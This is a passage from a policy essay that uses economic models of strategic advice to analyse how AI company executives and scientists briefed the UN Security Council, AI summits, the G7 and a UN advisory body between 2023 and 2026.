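Milgrom saw this problem. He assumed that the buyer could in effect verify the claim "I have reported everything I know", and left the case where the buyer cannot for others to study. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to release information such as earnings forecasts. His explanation was that investors cannot tell whether a manager has any news to release. They therefore cannot assume that a silent manager is hiding the worst possible news, because the manager may have nothing to report (Duke University,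 *Disclosure models*, 2025).

A company can hide a bad safety result when a government is unsure whether it ran the test. Suppose a test produces a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with every score equally likely, and the government thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the company ran it. The company publishes only scores above 1/3. When the government hears nothing, its best estimate of the score is also 1/3, because half of the silent companies never ran the test and would average 1/2, while the other half are hiding scores that average 1/6. The government therefore treats a company that scored near 0 as if it had scored 1/3. If the chance that the company ran the test rises to 90%, the threshold for publishing falls to about 0.24, and if the government is certain the company ran it, the threshold falls to zero.

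Governments could therefore learn a good deal from a list of the tests a company has run, even without a right to the results. Council members had no such list in July 2023 and did not know about Anthropic's study of biological weapons risks, so they could infer nothing when Clark gave no finding from it. But companies required to list their tests may stop running the ones they expect to fail.

Real listeners also seem to be less suspicious than Grossman's apple buyers. In the experiments in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, people with private information disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected listeners to react, and their expectations were correct on average. Withholding bad news would not have helped them if listeners had been as suspicious of silence as the theory assumes.

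Silence can have a more innocent explanation. Bond and Zeng (2018), in *Silence is Safest*, argued that a speaker who doesn't know what the audience wants may do best to say nothing. An executive briefing fifteen governments is in roughly this position, because news that a model is very good at finding software flaws might alarm one government and make another want to buy the model.

### Adding another expert

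*A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) examines whether a decision maker with a biased adviser gains by consulting a second one. In the model, the decision maker consults two experts in turn, both of whom know the truth. Consulting both always helps if they are biased in opposite directions, but is never better than consulting one if they are biased in the same direction.

Hearing a second expert with the opposite bias doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the truth is 0.5, one expert wants the listener to believe 0.6, and the other wants 0.4. The second expert will object if the first claims 0.6, but he would also object to an honest 0.5, so the listener can't simply side with whoever objects. Krishna and Morgan proved that the experts never fully reveal the truth when each speaks once, but that they may do so in a longer debate with a chance for rebuttal. Clark and Zeng had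 no such debate before the Council in 2023.

The order of speaking matters too. Suppose two experts both want a higher action than the listener does. They submit sealed answers, and the listener acts on the lower one. If one expert answers honestly, the other gains nothing by exaggerating, because the honest answer is lower and decides the outcome. So both can tell the truth, even though they lean the same way. The method fails if one expert hears the other's answer before giving his own, or if they agree on their answers beforehand. Council briefers speak one after another in public, so the Council doesn't get this benefit.

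The number of companies a body hears from is therefore a poor test of balance. Two frontier AI companies probably lean the same way on whether the law should hold them liable for accidents, so hearing from both adds little on that question. A company that sells access to its own models and a company that hosts other people's models are more likely to lean in opposite directions on whether developers should release models for anyone to download.

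*Cheap Talk*, a reference article by Krishna and Morgan (2018), lists contracts as a way to get better advice, alongside longer communication and more experts. A government that buys AI systems could make payment depend on whether the seller's claims hold up. The Security Council can't do this with its briefers because it buys nothing from them.

### When a company asks for regulation

If advice against the speaker's bias is the most precise kind, a company that asks for regulation of its own industry ought to be very believable. Similarly, US courts can admit some second-hand statements under the federal rules of evidence if they were so damaging to the speaker's interests that a reasonable person would have made them only if they were true.

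Regulation may not harm the company that asks for it. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes how a dominant firm can profit by making business more expensive for its competitors. The paper argues that it is better to compete against high-cost firms than low-cost ones, so the tactic can be profitable even if no rival goes out of business. Unlike a price war, it requires no period of losses. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

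The firm may even accept a rule that raises its own costs. According to Salop and Scheffman, the firm still gains if the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost does. If the firm has half the market, and customers and smaller rivals respond equally strongly to price, the rule must raise the rivals' marginal cost by more than three times as much as it raises the firm's average cost. If customers will buy at almost any price, the rivals' marginal cost only has to rise slightly more than the firm's average cost.

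Testing an AI model is largely a fixed cost, so the effect would probably come from small firms leaving the market or never entering it. A $10 million testing programme would cost 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, but 10% for one with sales of $100 million.

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) draws on Yandle's work as an economist reviewing proposed US regulations in the 1970s. He was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared he would get rid of them. He compared this to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they shut down legal competition. Yandle thought a carefully built regulation could protect an industry from competition while the public believed it served only the public interest. In *Bootleggers and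 Baptists in Retrospect*, he later called the theory novel but crude.

We can't judge whether a Sunday closing law is good from the bootlegger's support for it, because the law might both reduce drunkenness and enrich bootleggers. The same is true of AI rules. A single company can support them out of both concern and self-interest, with staff who sincerely fear the technology and shareholders who would welcome fewer competitors.

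A hypothetical example shows how much this ambiguity matters. Suppose a government thinks a licensing rule is as likely to be needed as not. A company that would only lose from the rule asks for it 60% of the time if it is needed and 10% if it is not. The company's request should raise the government's confidence that the rule is needed from 50% to about 86%. Now suppose the rule would also hurt the company's rivals, so the company asks for it 60% of the time if it is needed and 50% if it is not. The same request should then raise the government's confidence only to about 55%. A government that can't tell which kind of company it is dealing with, and thinks both equally likely, should end up at about 67%.

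The details of a proposal can help show whether an executive who calls for regulation is sincere or is trying to hurt smaller rivals. A duty that falls mainly on the largest developers, or a penalty that the executive's own company would be first to face, is hard to explain as an attack on smaller rivals. A general call for regulation fits either motive, and Clark's remarks in 2023 were mostly general. Companies' lobbying on specific bills is better evidence of their motives than their speeches are.

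### What the models leave out

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2009) models a case between cheap talk, where speakers can lie without penalty, and disclosure models, where they cannot lie at all. Speakers in this model can lie but suffer some penalty for it. They inflate their claims, listeners discount them, and at the top of the scale many different speakers make the same extreme claim. The model fits a Council briefing fairly well, because a briefer faces no perjury charge but speaks on a public record.

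Executives also brief the same bodies repeatedly, and protecting their reputations can make them less honest. *Good Lies* (2019) cites a 2001 result by the economist Stephen Morris, in which a concern for reputation leads even unbiased advisers to misreport. An executive who believes that a proposed safety rule would do harm may keep quiet about it, because he would sound like executives who simply dislike rules. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2025) finds that a decision maker who deals repeatedly with an adviser could in principle get the best possible outcome by threatening to punish bad advice. But carrying out the threat would hurt both sides, so they would renegotiate and typically end up with a compromise.

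In these theoretical models, the expert knows the truth. AI companies may not know the answers to the largest questions, since by Clark's own account developers do not fully understand their systems. Their forecasts could also be sincere but too high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to found AI companies. *Bayesian Bullshit* points to another kind of speaker the models leave out, one who neither knows nor cares whether a claim is true.

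In Crawford and Sobel's model, an expert's bias, b, is the gap between what the expert wants and what the listener wants, whether or not money is the cause. An academic who fears extinction more than the government does is biased in this sense, and so is a campaigner who dislikes large companies.

Listeners may not even know which way an expert is biased. A claim that a new model is dangerously capable may lead to stricter rules, which the company may or may not want, and it also advertises the model to investors. *Good Lies* reports a finding by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken that when investors are unsure of a stock analyst's motives, the analyst can truthfully reveal only bad news. Investors know that a biased analyst probably wants the price to go up, but with an AI executive it isn't clear which news counts as bad.

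Uncertainty about the direction of an expert's bias can improve communication. If the bias is 0.3 and the listener knows its direction, a single message cannot be informative. If the listener instead thinks that up and down are equally likely, the words "low" and "high" become informative, and the expected squared error falls from 0.083 to about 0.058. Making briefers declare their interests might therefore leave the listener with less information. That is a weak argument against disclosure at the Council, where everyone already knows that a chief executive has a stake. The argument also assumes that the listener has the odds right, and one who wrongly takes the expert to be neutral can be badly misled.

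The standard model also covers only one question. When there are several, an expert can sometimes be trusted to rank things even if he can't be trusted to say how large each one is. An executive who wants every danger to look small might still say honestly whether cyberattacks or biological weapons are the bigger worry, as long as his company doesn't care which one governments tackle first.

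## Company executives at AI summits and on a UN advisory body, 2023 to 2026

Executives who brief the Security Council only advise, and others decide, as in economists' models of expert advice. Other groups of governments have given executives a larger role. Since November 2023, company figures have helped write a UN report, joined a standing commission and signed declarations alongside presidents and prime ministers.

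| Role | What the company figure does | Example | What outsiders can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speaker | Gives governments information or opinions | G7 lunch, June 2026 | The speech, if someone publishes it |
| Adviser | Sits on a body that counsels governments or the UN | AI for Good Global Commission, 2026 | The membership list |
| Drafter | Helps to write a text that others will use | UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, 2023–24 | The finished text, but rarely who argued for what |
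| Signatory | Makes a promise in the company's name | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Whether the company did what it promised |

The roles can overlap. A company that helps to draft its own promise can make sure that the promise is easy to keep.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Sunak's government was already promoting an AI summit when Clark briefed the Council, and it took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Matt Clifford, who helped plan the summit and ran a firm that backs start-ups, expected about 100 guests, split roughly between ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society. He attributed the limit to the small venue and the wish for a focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023).

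The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) named 40 "industry and related organisations". UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) reported that half of them had their headquarters in the United States. But the list also included the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, both sharp critics of the big technology companies.

On the first day, developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind joined roundtables on subjects including risk thresholds, according to UKAuthority. Reporters could not attend these sessions, and the government later published short summaries that did not attribute points to individual speakers. Several companies had published their safety policies just before the summit at the government's request. In remarks that Anthropic later released, Amodei explained Anthropic's policy of tying stricter safeguards to the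 results of tests on its models. He called such policies a prototype for regulation and not a substitute for it.

Only states signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised the risks of advanced AI and the need to cooperate on them. The UK government told Parliament that 28 governments had signed. On the second day, Sunak met a smaller group of governments and developers that did not include China. His summary of that session listed ten companies and recorded a shared view that governments should help to test new models before release.

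Clark had asked the Council for something similar in July. But in April 2024 Politico reported that most of the big developers had still not given the UK's institute access to models before release. Clark told the site that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Later that year, the British and American institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

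Digiworrld's *Who’s going (and who’s not) to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) noted that critics had complained about the guest list for weeks. On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals, led by British trade unions and digital rights groups, wrote to Sunak. They called the summit a closed-door event that marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, and objected that the corporations building the systems were shaping the rules. The government replied that it had invited the right mix of expertise. This was fair as far as attendance went, but the companies also got a joint statement with governments on testing, while civil society got nothing comparable.

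### The Seoul commitments

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the next summit, a smaller event, on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, leaders met by video with executives such as Samsung's chairman, Jay Y. Lee. Ministers met in Seoul on the second day. Ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement.

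Companies signed a separate document, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The first sixteen signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* also listed firms from Europe, the Middle East and Asia among them, including China's Zhipu.ai. Four more companies signed later.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) describes three outcomes that the signatories were to achieve, which covered risk management, accountability and openness. Under the first, a company would:

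- assess the risks of a model before and during training and before release;
- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it;
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds, and what it would do if it could not.

Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the companies promised that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a system at all. They also promised to assign internal responsibility for this work and to tell the public how they were doing it, except where the details were sensitive. The UK government said that companies without a published safety framework were to publish one before the Paris summit.

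The companies had unusual control over these promises because each would write its own framework and choose its own thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published one four days before the summit, so these three were already doing much of what the Seoul text described. Firms such as Meta and Amazon had more to do to meet it.

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later counted published frameworks from twelve of the twenty companies that had signed. The other eight had either published nothing or published something that METR did not count. Several of the twelve frameworks appeared in the last days before the Paris summit. Elon Musk's company xAI met the deadline with a draft and said it would release a revised version within three months, but took about six.

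Companies have kept the promise of openness less consistently. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without the usual safety report, then published a short one about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google said it was keeping them. The dispute was hard to settle because the commitments set no deadline for reporting on a particular model.

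The promise to hold back a dangerous system is the hardest for outsiders to assess. Some evidence suggests that companies do hold back. In 2026 Anthropic at first restricted its Mythos model to cybersecurity defenders, and OpenAI limited a cybersecurity model to vetted teams. But each company's own framework defines its Seoul promise, so a company can keep the promise by changing the framework. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and dropped an earlier pledge not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards in place.

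No government or independent body is responsible for judging whether companies comply with the commitments. The UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has had one recorded update since publication, which added signatories. Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report prepared for the summit, told Tech Monitor (2024) that the voluntary commitment would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". California and the EU have since turned parts of the commitments into law, so the largest developers now risk fines if they don't have a safety framework.

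The Seoul commitments were still more useful than a speech, because outsiders could use them to list the firms that had missed a deadline. Clark had made no promises to the Security Council, so there was nothing to check his later conduct against.

### Paris and New Delhi

France and India co-chaired the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was much larger than Bletchley, with participants from more than 100 countries, according to the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave a public speech, and President Emmanuel Macron hosted a private dinner for leaders and executives at the Élysée Palace. Macron also announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in AI in France.

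The companies that signed the Seoul commitments were supposed to present their promised frameworks at the Paris summit. In Seoul, governments had also said they would work with companies, academics and civil society to develop proposals on severe risks in time for Paris. Neither happened in any organised way. According to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, the programme included no follow-up with these companies. The summit set no shared thresholds, so each company continued to judge its own thresholds.

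Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, told a columnist published in the Deccan Herald that the summit should have turned the voluntary commitments into compulsory safety tests. In a statement after the summit, Amodei called it a missed opportunity and said that governments should enforce transparency about companies' safety policies. Anthropic already published its policy, so such a rule would have required little change from Anthropic and more from its less open rivals.

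The Paris summit's final statement called for open, inclusive and ethical AI and warned against market concentration. According to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), 58 countries signed it, but the United States and the UK did not. Companies did not sign it, though some joined a separate coalition on AI's environmental effects.

Civil society had more opportunity to take part in Paris than at Bletchley, mostly at side events. At one, the economist Joseph Stiglitz argued that companies' interests were not aligned with society's, according to *Paris AI Summit summary* by Knott, an academic who attended. Knott wondered how any of this could influence the agreements that leaders signed.

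India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It was even bigger, and combined a trade exhibition with speeches by Altman, Amodei, Pichai and others. Prime Minister Narendra Modi also met chief executives at a separate roundtable. Altman said publicly that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, an idea Guterres had raised at the Council in 2023. Eighty-eight countries and international organisations supported the leaders' declaration, this time including the United States, China and the UK.

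AI developers, including several Indian firms, also signed a text in New Delhi. They promised to share aggregated data on how people use AI, so that governments could study the effects on jobs, and to improve testing in more languages. These promises could be useful to governments, especially those whose languages the developers had neglected. But they don't cover when a company should hold back a model, and they let companies choose which usage data governments see.

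Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. A Swiss minister has called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process in AI governance (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026).

### The UN's High-level Advisory Body

Guterres told the Council in July 2023 that he was convening an advisory board on AI. The board started work on 26 October, a week before the Bletchley summit, and had 12 months to recommend how the world should govern AI. Its members were selected more openly than Council briefers. The UN's public call for nominations, reproduced in eTrade for all's *High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, let people nominate themselves and promised a balance of regions, genders, ages and disciplines. Guterres chose 39 members from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations'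 *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*.

At least five of the 39 worked for technology companies:

- James Manyika, a senior vice president of Google's parent company, Alphabet
- Mira Murati, chief technology officer of OpenAI
- Hiroaki Kitano, chief technology officer of Sony
- Natasha Crampton, chief responsible AI officer of Microsoft
- Nazneen Rajani, a researcher at Hugging Face

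ITWeb Africa's *Google exec Manyika to co-chair UN’s AI advisory body* reported that Manyika was also one of the two co-chairs. The other was Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI. Yi Zeng, who had briefed the Council alongside Clark, was a member too.

The United Nations listed Manyika under Zimbabwe and Murati under Albania. These are their countries of origin, but the listings let two executives of Californian companies count towards the Body's 33 countries. A list of employers can also miss members' financial interests. The UN listed Jaan Tallinn as co-founder of a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, but he had also led an early investment round in Anthropic.

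All members served in a personal capacity, so they could not commit their employers to anything. This arrangement lets an executive disagree with her company in private, but she keeps her salary and shares. The UN's separate disclosure rules determine whether she has to declare them.

The final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, made seven recommendations in September 2024: an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, an exchange for technical standards, a network for training and skills, a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. None would impose binding duties on developers. The members considered an international agency with its own powers but decided not to recommend one yet.

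The five company members probably don't explain this mild result, because they were a small minority and several powerful governments would have opposed an agency anyway. The report presents a collective view without attributing arguments to members, so readers can't tell what Manyika or Murati pushed for. The Council is more transparent in this respect, since anyone can read exactly what Clark said there.

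The Body had far more effect than Clark's briefing. In August 2025 the General Assembly established the scientific panel that the Body had recommended, as IISD recounts, and also created the policy dialogue. The Body's members had a year to work on a text that the Secretary-General wanted to use, whereas Clark had one morning with an audience that had no decision to make.

### Lunch with the G7

On 17 June 2026, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, had a working lunch with AI executives in Évian-les-Bains, France. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind attended, along with the heads of smaller companies from Europe, Canada, Japan and India. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) describes the lunch as only the second formal session between leaders and private companies at a G7 summit, after a 2011 meeting with internet executives,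 and states that no G7 leader was an expert on AI.

The lunch was closed, so public knowledge of it comes mainly from attendees who chose to talk. OpenAI briefed reporters, while Anthropic declined to comment. Altman asked for an international forum to set testing standards and provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks". According to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2026), he said companies should not be left to handle safety alone, much as Clark had told the Council three years earlier.

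Amodei and Hassabis wanted a US-led coalition, according to anonymous sources cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Amodei reportedly proposed cooperation on access to frontier models and a chip trade that would exclude China. He also raised the risks of cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

Each of these proposals had commercial value for the speaker, though it may also have been good policy. Five days earlier, US export controls had led Anthropic to take its newest models offline, so the company badly needed agreed rules on foreign access. OpenAI sells access to its models, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that common standards could help secure "continued access to the frontier models", according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). Aidan Gomez of Canada's Cohere told the leaders that the G7 should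 produce the second most capable AI as well as the most capable, a natural view for a smaller developer in a G7 country. Two of the three largest labs were also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Constantin's *AI rivals Altman, Amodei, Hassabis head to G7 summit* (2026).

Axios' *New global order* (2026) overstated the companies' power when it described them as the equivalent of nation-states. It based this partly on Altman and Hassabis sitting on either side of President Trump at the lunch. The US government had just forced one of the companies represented there to withdraw its best products, and the lunch produced no binding commitments.

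### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The policy dialogue that the Advisory Body had recommended was open to every UN member state and first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The advance programme, in the Internet Society's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), gave companies a small role, and no executive was due to speak at the opening. Yossi Matias of Google and Jian Wang, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, were to sit on panels with academics, officials and campaigners. Rashid Khan of the Indian company Yellow.ai was to co-chair a session with a minister from Gabon.

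The programme did not list Altman, Amodei or Hassabis, though it did not yet name the speakers for the session on safe AI. On that evidence, the heads of the leading labs made time for the G7 leaders but not for the forum where most poorer countries have a seat.

The two audiences may also have wanted different things. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that in consultations before the meeting, governments ranked help with building AI skills and infrastructure first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first. An executive who came to talk about catastrophic risk would have been discussing a subject that many of the governments thought less urgent.

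Companies had a more prominent role in the AI for Good Global Commission, another UN-linked body launched that month. Its members, about 44 in all, include heads of state, the leaders of UN agencies, Clark, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, who are presumably also potential customers for its corporate members.

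### The Paris Call, November 2026

On 9 November 2026, seven weeks after the three chief executives briefed the Security Council, Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many by video. Governments and companies, which had signed separate texts in Seoul, signed the same one this time, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives six states and ten companies, so the list may have changed within a day or two.

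Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, even during training and internal use. The signatories jointly promised to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Both sets of promises go further than those made in Seoul, where each company agreed mainly to follow its own framework.

The Paris Call is weaker in other ways. It has no thresholds, no deadline and no promise to abandon a model that a company cannot make safe. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice, which allows a company to carry on as before. The French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Google and Meta had signed in Seoul.

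## December 2024 and September 2025: the Council hears scientists

The Council held its second formal meeting on AI on 19 December 2024, seventeen months after Clark's briefing. The United States held the presidency, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the meeting. The Secretary-General briefed the Council, as did Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University. South Korea called the third meeting for 24 September 2025 and invited two professors, Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi. All four scientists are prominent researchers, whereas Clark worked on policy. But LeCun worked for a company that was giving away some of the most capable models of the day, and Li was running a start-up that Blinken did not mention when he introduced her.

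### The American meeting

According to the Associated Press' *Blinken is avoiding Ukraine and the Middle East* (2024), this was probably Blinken's last trip to the UN as secretary of state. Neither of the two Council meetings he chaired that day was about Ukraine or the Middle East, subjects on which the United States often disagreed with China and Russia. AI may have appealed to him partly because it was a safer subject.

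In its concept note, the US asked how states could reduce the risks of AI while avoiding a "patchwork of global governance" that might hamper innovation and keep the benefits from developing countries. Security Council Report listed three other questions from the note, on responsible use, digital divides and military safeguards, and none of the four was about the duties of AI companies.

Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, told the meeting he had found the note "quite entertaining". He accused the Americans of wanting international governance that would exempt some industries and states, according to the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024). He cited nothing in the note that would exempt anyone, and most of his examples came from trade, climate policy and sanctions. Still, the patchwork question treated conflicting rules as a danger, which is how large AI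 companies tend to see them.

The US gave no public reason for choosing LeCun or Li. The programme entry in the UN's *Ministerial-level briefing on artificial intelligence (AI)* listed "one or more civil society representatives", a label that fit LeCun, a Meta employee, as loosely as the UK's "civil society experts" had fit Clark. Blinken named both of LeCun's employers, Meta and New York University, but the Chinese and Guyanese ambassadors later thanked "Professors" LeCun and Li without mentioning Meta.

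Both briefers worked in the United States, so the Americans did not attempt the balance the UK had struck in 2023 by including one speaker from China. LeCun's views on models that anyone can download also suited the administration. In July 2024 an agency of the US Commerce Department had advised against restricting such models, at least for the time being.

### LeCun's case for open models

LeCun told the Council that within a decade everyone would have a virtual staff of AI assistants, available through phones and smart glasses (Meta was already selling the glasses). If people got most of their information through AI, he argued, the assistants would have to cover every language and represent many cultures and values. He added that many governments would find it unacceptable for a handful of companies to control what their citizens read and watch. He concluded that foundation models, the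 large general models that developers adapt to particular tasks, had to be free and open source, and that data centres around the world should train them jointly.

He asked governments to collect cultural material and provide supercomputers in several regions for training a shared model, and to unify their regulations so that nothing hindered open-source models. With the second request, he came close to answering the American question about a patchwork of regulations. Meta also wanted unified regulations. That summer it had decided not to release a new model in the European Union, and had blamed unpredictable regulation.

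As evidence, LeCun cited the success of Meta's Llama models, which people had downloaded 650 million times since mid-2023 and used to publish 85,000 derived models. Demand for the models was real, but some of his other claims were weaker. He said that infrastructure software always ends up open source, and that the software of mobile networks is "entirely open-source". Much mobile network software is proprietary and belongs to equipment makers such as Ericsson, Huawei and Nokia. Llama was not open source in the usual sense either, because Meta's licence prohibited some uses and required the very largest companies to ask for permission. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, had been complaining about this since 2023.

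LeCun agreed that foundation models needed rigorous testing. But he said there was "no evidence" that current AI posed an existential risk, or even a significantly greater threat than search engines and textbooks. On the comparison with textbooks, the published evidence was mixed:

- In July 2024 Meta had reported a trial in which Llama gave people no significant help in planning a chemical or biological attack, compared with using the internet alone. LeCun did not cite it, though it supported him.
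- In September 2024 OpenAI had rated its o1 model a medium risk in this area, because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

LeCun's claim that current systems "cannot really reason or plan" did not last long. The next day OpenAI announced o3, which did well on a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles that earlier language models had mostly failed. By July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. LeCun could reply that puzzles and proofs are very different from the physical world, his main concern, but a diplomat who believed him would have expected slower progress.

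He did expect AI to surpass human intellect eventually. According to the UN's automatic transcript, he said this would happen "probably over the next decade or two", and then said that such systems would do what people told them and stay under human control. The editors of the official record joined the two sentences, so that the decade or two seems to describe how long the systems will obey. In both versions, he said that guardrails would shape the systems' behaviour much as inviolable laws would shape people's, but he did not explain how anyone would build them.

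LeCun also left out military uses, which were probably the most relevant to the Security Council. He listed work with Llama in farming, education, health care, manufacturing and environmental protection. The month before, the press had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model. Meta had also opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors that month.

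### Two companies, two pictures of AI

| | Clark of Anthropic, July 2023 | LeCun of Meta, December 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current AI | Increasingly able to do expert work, but unpredictable | Good with text, but unable to reason or plan |
| Main worry | Misuse, hidden faults and the power of a few firms | A few firms controlling people's information |
| Remedy | Governments learn to test the models | Anyone can download the models |
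| Employer's business | Selling access to models it keeps private | Advertising, with models given away |

Both men told the Council that too few companies controlled AI, and each proposed a remedy that left his employer's business intact. Government testing would not stop Anthropic from selling access to Claude. Free models cost Meta little because, as its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had written in July 2024, Meta's business was not selling access to models. Free models also put downward pressure on the prices Anthropic and OpenAI could charge.

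Clark's and LeCun's views lead to opposite policies. If Clark was right about misuse, releasing a very capable model for anyone to download is dangerous, because the developer cannot take it back. If LeCun was right, customers and governments had less reason to value the caution Anthropic advertised.

Experts with opposing interests are most useful when they can answer each other, but Clark and LeCun spoke seventeen months apart. Half of the Council's ten elected members changed in between. LeCun did not mention Clark's briefing. The UK's deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, mentioned the 2023 meeting but not that Clark, from a different company, had described the technology very differently there.

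It is also possible that each man simply said what he had long believed, and there is good evidence for this. LeCun argued in *Scientific American* in 2019, more than three years before the first Llama model, that intelligent machines would have no natural urge to dominate people. In 2022 he published a long paper on why AI needed to learn how the physical world works. At the Council he described text-based systems, the kind Meta was distributing, as seriously limited, which someone promoting Meta's products would be unlikely to do. Meta's strategy later diverged from his opinions. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly. LeCun left around the end of that year to start his own company, and kept making the same scientific argument.

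Clark's record is similar. He co-wrote a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, three years before Anthropic was founded. In 2021, he and the researcher Jess Whittlestone proposed that governments measure and monitor AI systems.

So both were probably sincere, and nobody at Meta or Anthropic needed to tell them what to say. But companies can hire and promote people whose beliefs suit the business, and the Council's presidency can then choose a company whose views suit the meeting. A diplomat who trusts LeCun completely still doesn't know whether another equally honest and eminent scientist would have told the Council the opposite.

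### Li's briefing and her start-up

Blinken introduced Li as a Stanford professor, the co-director of its Institute for Human-Centered AI and a member of the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board. She was also co-founder and chief executive of World Labs, which builds AI models of three-dimensional spaces. World Labs had announced $230 million in funding three months before the meeting, according to Reuters' *'AI godmother' Fei-Fei Li raises $230 million to launch AI startup* (2024). Its investors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the investment arms of the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Fortune's *Fei-Fei Li*, a profile from that period, described her as on temporary leave from her Stanford professorship.

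Li told the Council that she had recently focused on "spatial intelligence", meaning AI that perceives and interacts with three-dimensional worlds. She said the work had shown her some of the most exciting frontiers of innovation, such as robots that could save lives in disaster zones. Her start-up worked in this field, but she did not name it. She had no duty to do so, and the company was public knowledge, but members heard from two people with industry jobs that day and Blinken had identified only one of them as such.

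Her advice had little obvious connection to World Labs. She thought a few very large corporations and certain countries dominated AI because training it took so much computing power and data. She therefore wanted governments to invest in AI as well as regulate it, by paying for basic research and education and by copying on a global scale an American pilot programme that gives researchers access to computers and public data. She also proposed a multilateral AI research institute, a network of hubs that would pool countries' resources and set norms for responsible development.

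University laboratories would gain most from such spending, and Li helped to run one of the best known. A start-up might also gain from public research and trained staff. But her institute had been asking the US government for shared public computing since 2020, before World Labs existed, so the idea can't have started with the company.

She spoke briefly about danger, saying that the capabilities that help people can also harm them, and named algorithmic bias, disinformation and the misuse of autonomous systems. She thought researchers still understood little about the scale of these problems and asked for a global research agenda. She did not discuss catastrophic risks or whether developers should release their models openly, although that August she had opposed a California safety bill partly because she thought it would hurt open models.

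Li spoke by video and apologised for having to leave early, so she could not have answered many questions. South Korea's ambassador, Hwang Joon-kook, later warned that AI might escape human control, which contradicted LeCun's assurance. He thanked both briefers but did not raise the point with LeCun.

The meeting ended without a resolution or a Council statement. On 24 December the General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI, drafted by South Korea and the Netherlands, but 165 states had backed it in committee before LeCun and Li spoke. In October, on Switzerland's initiative, the Council had issued a statement committing to consider scientific advances more systematically.

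### South Korea invites two academics

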